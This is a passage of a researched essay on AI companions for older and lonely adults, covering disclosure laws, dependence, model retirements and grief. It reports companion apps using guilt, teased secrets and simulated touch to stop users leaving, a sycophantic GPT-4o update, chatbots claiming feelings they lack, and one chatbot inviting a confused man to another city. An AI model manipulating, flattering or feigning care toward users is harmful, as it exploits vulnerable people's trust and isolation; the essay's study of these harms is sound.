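The comparison with novels also has a weakness, because an AI companion, unlike a character in a novel, can answer users who ask whether it is real and can say that it missed them while they were away. Users therefore need to be able to recognize such replies as part of the fiction, which Wongbandue apparently could not do.

Someone who knows that a companion is a machine can still be misled about its abilities. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, cite Leong and Selinger's term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for designs that lead people to assume abilities a robot doesn't have, for instance by expressing an emotion it doesn't feel. If ElliQ told Worrell that it had been worried about her, she might believe it without taking ElliQ for a person. A notice saying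 "this is AI" would not correct her mistake. For users like her, this mistake is a more common risk than believing the robot is a person, and the fiction reply answers it only if she also treats the worry as fiction.

### What people say they would want

In June 2020, Berridge and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults aged 25 to 88, with an average age of 64, and showed them pictures of ElliQ and another companion robot. In one question, they asked respondents to imagine having dementia and say how comfortable they would be if the person who mainly supported them let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human.

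About 44% would be very uncomfortable and another 26% somewhat uncomfortable. Older respondents were slightly less comfortable with the idea than younger ones, and women less than men. People who were highly confident with computers were more comfortable. About a quarter of the sample reported memory problems and 30% had a parent with a history of dementia, but neither group's answers differed reliably from everyone else's.

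The respondents were also sceptical about the benefits. One wrote that such devices offer "the illusion of intimacy without actual intimacy". When asked whether a talking companion would make them feel less lonely, 69% said it probably or definitely would not, and older respondents were less likely to think it would.

These answers support the Sparrows up to a point. Most people seem to put some limit on how much truth they would give up for comfort, at least when they imagine the situation from outside. But the respondents were 96% white and unusually well educated, had joined an online research panel, and answered before today's chatbots existed. None was known to have dementia, and sixteen commented that if they did have it, they wouldn't have an opinion or care. Worrell took time to warm to ElliQ, so people's predictions about living with a machine may not be very accurate.

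The survey also asked only about mistaking a machine for a human, and a companion need not cause that mistake. Berridge and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies which found that non-speaking robots, mostly plush pets, may reduce agitation and loneliness in dementia care, though the studies were of low to moderate quality. A robot cat may soothe a person with dementia without anyone telling them it is human. Since 31% of respondents were comfortable even with being deceived into thinking a machine was human, families could ask people what they would want while they can still say.

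### Laws that rely on reminders

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires a clear spoken or written notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. This description fits ElliQ better than an ordinary Echo. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

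California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and gives adults less. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Reminders every three hours are required only for users the operator knows are minors. The reasonable-person test fits badly with cognitive decline, because if most people could tell that a character is artificial, the operator may owe no notice to a man with dementia who can't.

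China has paid more attention to older users. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on humanlike AI services. Services would have to remind users that they are dealing with AI, including through pop-up messages at first use and when someone shows signs of relying on the service too much. They would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers would have to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and would have to alert that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. The draft barred services from simulating an older user's relatives, which would rule out a companion that speaks in a daughter's voice. The regulation that later made Doubao withdraw its companion characters may differ from this draft.

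An emergency contact could help someone in Wongbandue's position more than another notice would. His family already knew that he was confused, but they had no warning that a chatbot had invited him to another city.

### Can reminders reduce attachment?

The label experiments are weaker evidence for reminders than they may seem. They compare people who think they are talking to a person with people who think they are talking to an AI, so they estimate the effect of learning that a companion is an AI. Worrell has known since the first day that ElliQ is a robot, so a reminder every three hours would give her no new information, and the experiments don't estimate its effect.

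Knowing what the partner is doesn't prevent a bond, as Hwang and colleagues note, citing decades of parasocial research. Users of Replika chose an app that advertises itself as AI, and some became attached anyway. Reminding users at an emotional moment that no person is there might still weaken the bond, though Reeves and Nass doubted that people could keep this in mind for long.

If reminders do have an effect, the results of Rubin and colleagues suggest that people would probably still find the companion perceptive but feel less sure that it cares. That could lead a dependent user to turn to other people, or it could take away some of the comfort without changing how much they use the companion. For someone with nobody else to turn to, it might even feel like rejection.

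People may also forget reminders. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of their 931 participants who did not correctly recall what the researchers had told them about who wrote the advice, despite three reminders in a task of about nine minutes. Many of those excluded had probably been in the group that received no label, because that group ended up the smallest. Even so, the figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes a notice will protect people with poor memories.

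Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could randomly assign several hundred older people to three versions of the same companion. One would show a single notice on the first day, another would show a notice every three hours, and the third would answer truthfully whenever someone asks if it is real and never claim feelings it doesn't have. After three months, the researchers could measure attachment, dependence and loneliness in each group. The third version might have helped Wongbandue, because it would put the truth in the conversation, where he was looking for it.

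## How does depending on an AI companion differ from depending on a person?

Depending on other people is normal and often healthy. A woman may ring her sister whenever she is upset, sleep badly when her husband is away and feel unsettled when her usual carer goes on holiday. If the Guangzhou questionnaire had asked about her sister instead of an AI, she might have scored high for emotional dependence, but few people would think she had a problem. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), the psychologist Brooke Feeney found that people whose partners responded well when they needed help tended to be more self-sufficient.

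De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people can depend on an AI companion in much the same way as on a person, and may even draw enough security from it to manage the rest of their lives better. That benefit is the main thing that makes depending on a husband healthy, but De Freitas considers the evidence that AI companions provide it tentative. In one six-week study, though, students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students who didn't.

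### Why confide in a chatbot?

Some of the differences between a chatbot and a person attract older people to the chatbot. For *Designing with Tensions*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 in Singapore who had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to express or reflect on their emotions. Their average age was nearly 66. Six lived alone, and three used AI every day.

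Several people turned to AI late at night. A 63-year-old woman who lived alone talked to AI when she couldn't sleep, because it might be close to midnight and she didn't want to disturb her friends. A 76-year-old woman, who also lived alone, worried that anyone she rang might be busy, whereas AI was always available.

Others had people they could confide in but preferred not to. A 77-year-old woman would not complain to her son because he would probably think she was nagging. A 75-year-old man said older people want to save face and find it embarrassing to tell a friend or neighbour about their problems. AI never told him he was a lousy person. Another participant liked having a private space where nobody could see what she typed, though the company that runs a chatbot may well store it.

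Shi and colleagues conclude that many participants, even some who lived with family, turned to AI because they had few alternatives, not because they preferred it. Their main example is the 77-year-old woman, but they describe her as living with family in one part of the paper and living alone in another.

### A partner that needs nothing

People who depend on a friend can also help that friend, but an AI companion doesn't need their help. This may matter for older people's health as well as their happiness. In *Providing social support may be more beneficial than receiving it* (2003), Stephanie Brown and colleagues followed 423 older married couples for five years. People who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die during that time. Receiving support was not linked to a lower risk of death. The researchers adjusted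 for health, but remaining differences in health could still explain the result, because healthier people find it easier to help others.

An AI companion's lack of needs can also be an advantage. A woman who has nursed her husband for ten years may be glad of company she doesn't have to look after.

Software can also act as if it needs its user. In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health that Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. Some users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, and that they had a duty to look after them. The researchers thought this sense of duty distinguished dependence on Replika from dependence on other technology. Reddit posts can't show how common the feeling is, since people with strong feelings about Replika are more likely to write about it.

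De Freitas attributes the feeling to people's urges to care for anyone who seems distressed and to seek comfort when they are distressed themselves. A user who feels both urges has reason to stay, because leaving would mean losing a source of comfort and seeming to abandon someone who needs her. He suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to care for. This is still a hypothesis, but a plausible one, because older viewers in Zou and Huang's study reported empathy for AI characters who said they were lonely.

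As far as anyone knows, caring for an AI companion helps nobody, although it may feel like caring for a neighbour. If a widow stays at home to keep her companion company instead of visiting her neighbour, the neighbour misses a visit.

### Always available and slow to disagree

Chatbots answer at any hour, whereas people go to bed, lose patience and sometimes tell a friend that she is in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots affirm the user's view much more often than people do. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model because it made replies too flattering or agreeable.

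If an AI does disagree with a user, the user can turn to another one, which isn't possible with a daughter. A 67-year-old man told Shi and colleagues that if one AI doesn't give him the answer he wants, he keeps switching to others until he gets it.

Friends aren't impartial either. The 63-year-old woman found that hers could be biased, while AI didn't know her or them personally. The people interviewed also didn't believe everything they read. A 76-year-old man treated the replies as "opinion only", and another participant rejected some of the medical advice he received.

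Constant availability also makes it harder to end a conversation. A friend on the phone at midnight will eventually want to sleep, but a chatbot can keep replying indefinitely, and some apps actively discourage people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that between 12% and 23% of conversations in three datasets included a farewell, and that people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say one. This fits the Media Equation well, since nobody needs to say goodbye to a program before closing it.

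The researchers then had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the reply. In 37% of the 1,200 conversations, the app used one of six tactics to keep the user talking. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at a secret or a photo, and others described the character grabbing the user's wrist.

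In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was probably low, because most people stop typing after they say goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. But these were brief, controlled chats, so an isolated person who has talked to the same companion for two years might respond quite differently.

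People use guilt too. A grandmother may ask her visitors whether they are leaving already, but she will be alone once they have gone. When an AI companion asks the same question, the company behind it gains, because it can earn more from subscriptions and advertising if people stay longer.

### No hug and no neighbour

In *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors*, Desai (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler, who used ElliQ and liked having it greet her when she came back from a conference. But she sees it as a supplement to human company, and points out that it "can't give you a hug". It also can't bring soup or drive someone to the doctor.

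Whether an AI companion can detect a fall depends on its design. The assistants in Pemberton and colleagues' simulated home could call for help after a fall. An ordinary chatbot on a phone cannot tell whether a woman has fallen or gone shopping, because she stops typing in both cases. A friend who talks to her at nine every morning would start to worry if she had not been in touch by ten.

Like an AI companion, a daughter who lives 300 miles away can't give a hug or hear a fall, but she can ring the neighbour who has a key. De Freitas suggests that this link to other people may be one reason why, in the UBC trial, texting a fellow student relieved loneliness better than texting a chatbot did.

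An AI companion can't introduce someone to friends or relatives of its own, as a person can, but it can encourage people to contact those they already know. According to Sekuler, ElliQ reminds its users to schedule social events and connect with friends and family. This could be useful to Jan Worrell, who has neighbours and a yoga class, but it would do little for someone whose friends have died.

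People can use an AI companion without giving up that wider circle. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 88% of users saw family or friends in person at least one day a week. However, most of those users were young, and keeping a social circle is harder in old age.

### When the chatbot suggests a friend

General chatbots also suggest turning to friends, relatives or professionals, often as a safety measure when a conversation becomes emotional. Shi and colleagues found that these suggestions could hurt users. A 58-year-old woman who lived alone described "a feeling of rejection", and others felt the chatbot was pushing them away. A 50-year-old man objected that the AI was now controlling whether the conversation continued.

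Reminders that the chatbot is only a machine could have a similar effect. A 68-year-old woman said its replies began with encouragement and comfort, but the disclaimer at the end made her feel she was being "wiped off". These accounts suggest how the notices New York requires might feel to someone who is upset. Participants accepted that there should be limits, but they minded most when the chatbot changed its tone before they had finished saying what was wrong.

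The 76-year-old woman who lived alone thought she would have a breakdown if AI were her only option and it told her it could no longer help. The situation was hypothetical, and she used AI only several times a month, but her remark illustrates a dilemma for designers. Suppose she tells a chatbot at midnight that nobody would notice if she disappeared. If it suggests that she ring a friend, she may feel dismissed, and she may have nobody to ring. If it continues the conversation, she gets some comfort that night but also another reason to turn to it the next night, and the people who could visit her don't learn that she is unhappy. Conversation is also not enough if she is in danger.

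Shi and colleagues accept that a system must interrupt when there is a serious risk of harm. In other cases they would let the user decide when to stop, though they acknowledge that this could deepen people's reliance on AI or delay professional help. The 77-year-old woman wanted the chatbot to offer her the choice to continue or stop. A 70-year-old man thought it should respond to early signs, such as repeated mentions of sleeplessness, instead of waiting for a crisis.

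A good friend usually hears the whole story before suggesting a doctor, and asks the following week how the appointment went. A chatbot with a memory could do both. The interviews don't show whether that would help, because Shi and colleagues did not check whether people who felt rejected later contacted anyone. They also argue that such interruptions are worse for older people because they have fewer alternatives, but they interviewed nobody under 50 for comparison.

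### When a company changes or closes the companion

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions (2025)* warns both that a relationship with an AI has no natural end and that the company behind the AI can end it by withdrawing the product.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had returned people's advances now replied "let's change the subject". Late in March, Luka let users who had joined earlier go back to the old version.

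ChatGPT users had a similar experience in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many found colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the month before and the month after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. Some wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Mental health words such as "depressed" appeared in 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss and in 15% of the ChatGPT posts that did. De Freitas noted that such words are not a clinical assessment, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users.

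OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, explaining that some paying subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and preferred its conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people were trying to make their own. Users protested for practical reasons as well as out of affection. Of the 1,482 posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 (27%) expressed a relationship with the model, and in others users complained that the change had disrupted their work.

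The same change can be a loss for some users and a safety measure for others. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. China's government has gone further. Its rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, ban services that induce emotional dependence, Sixth Tone reports. Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion feature that day, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to another app before deletion. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026) describes Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words.

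Li is 24, and most published accounts of such losses come from younger people. The nearest thing to evidence from older users is a survey of 120 Replika users, with an average age of 51.5, in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). They rated how much they would mourn various losses on a 100-point scale, and Replika averaged 64, above a favourite brand (47) but below a pet (75). They expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, but to be about as disappointed to lose either. The researchers recruited them from Replika's official online communities with the help of its chief executive, so they were probably some of its most devoted users.

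In two experiments in the same paper, users of various AI companions, mostly in or near their thirties, were asked to imagine that an update had changed their companion.

| Imagined update | Expected mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (320 people)** | |
| No change | 8.5 |
| The companion becomes cold and rejecting | 50.6 |
| It becomes cold, but users can go back to the old version | 39.0 |
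| **Second experiment (302 people)** | |
| No change | 13.9 |
| It understands language better | 21.4 |
| It can talk to thousands more people and love hundreds of them | 40.0 |

Being able to reverse a change to an AI companion reduced the expected mourning but did not remove it. Improving the companion could also cause mourning if it made the relationship seem less special.

*AI Gossip (2025)* describes how children mourned Moxie, a talking robot, when they learned they would lose it. ElliQ's owners could face a similar loss, since a company that has shipped only a few thousand robots may not outlast its customers.

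People leave too, sometimes without notice, and a care agency can replace an old man's favourite carer as easily as a company can replace a model. But the carer can object, say goodbye and perhaps visit him afterwards. An agency's decision also affects a limited number of clients, whereas a software update can change millions of people's companions on the same day.

### Is it like bereavement?

Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, questioned 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time it closed in 2023. Most experienced the closure as a death, either literal or metaphorical, and many dealt with the approaching end together with their companion. Scientific American reports that a user called Mike told Banks he hoped his companion, Anne, could come back. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that others held digital funerals, and notes that no major companion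 platform has designed an ending for its users.

People can grieve deeply for a partner that isn't human. Harvard Health's *Losing a pet can trigger grief as intense as human loss* reports a 2026 study which suggested that grief for a pet can be as strong and last as long as grief for a person. Replika users expected to mourn their companion almost as much as a pet, but the evidence doesn't show that losing an AI is nearly as bad as losing a husband. The Replika users were imagining a loss, nobody asked them to compare it with a person's death, and the Reddit analysis covered only a month afterwards.

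Losing an AI companion also differs from losing a person. A dead husband can't come back, but most Soulmate users coped by recreating their companions on other platforms. Some of these copies may have been fairly satisfying, since even the plain Study Bot that Hwang and colleagues built prompted some attachment. But the possibility of getting a companion back may also make its loss harder to accept. Users can also blame the company when its decision causes the loss. Posts about Replika that mentioned refunds rose from 3 before the update to 321 after it.

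When an AI companion changes instead of disappearing, the loss may be closer to losing someone to dementia than to death. A woman whose husband has dementia may feel that she has lost him although he is sitting beside her, and a Replika user can feel something similar about a companion that has changed but kept its name and face. But the husband still needs her care, and friends and relatives usually understand why she is sad. Banks told Syracuse University iSchool that people who lose an AI companion may grieve deeply with no support. An 85-year-old who is already embarrassed about her fondness for a robot might not tell anyone that she is grieving.

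### Could an AI be a friend?

A user can feel some of these differences straight away, such as the lack of a hug. Others appear only when something goes wrong. She may not miss a wider circle of people until she comes home from hospital, or think about the company behind her companion until it changes the companion. But if nobody at the other end cares about her, she may never notice, because the conversation can be as warm as one with someone who does.

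Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this difference is decisive. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes Miriam, a 72-year-old who was unhappy after a break with her son. Miriam decided that Paro, a robot seal, was sad too, and stroked it to console it. Turkle accepts that this comforted Miriam, but argues that she was still alone, because Paro could not understand what a son is or what it means to lose one. She also fears that people who get used to the appearance of care will come to expect less from each other. Like the Sparrows, the philosopher Alexis Elder objects to the deception. In *Friendship, Robots, and Social Media* (2018), she compares robots that pass for friends to counterfeit money.

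John Danaher disagrees in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He argues that nobody can look inside a friend's mind, so people judge whether a friend cares by how the friend behaves over time. If a robot behaved just as consistently, they would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He adds that even if robots can't offer the deepest kind of friendship, they can still be useful and enjoyable company, which is all that many human friendships offer. Helen Ryland (2021) argues that friendship comes in degrees, so a relationship may count as a friendship even if it lacks some of the usual features.

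Danaher's argument suits the companions people might have one day better than most of those they have now. A friend who became cold overnight on a regulator's order, or who invented a secret whenever someone tried to leave, would fail his test on behaviour alone. Users may also care about more than how a companion behaves towards them. In De Freitas and colleagues' second experiment, people expected to mourn a companion that could love hundreds of others, even though the description did not say it would treat them any worse.

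His more modest claim, that a machine can be good company, is much easier to accept. It fits Anthony Niemiec, who likes having ElliQ in the house and sends it away when he has had enough. Good company is less help to someone who relies on a companion to feel that somebody cares whether she is alive.
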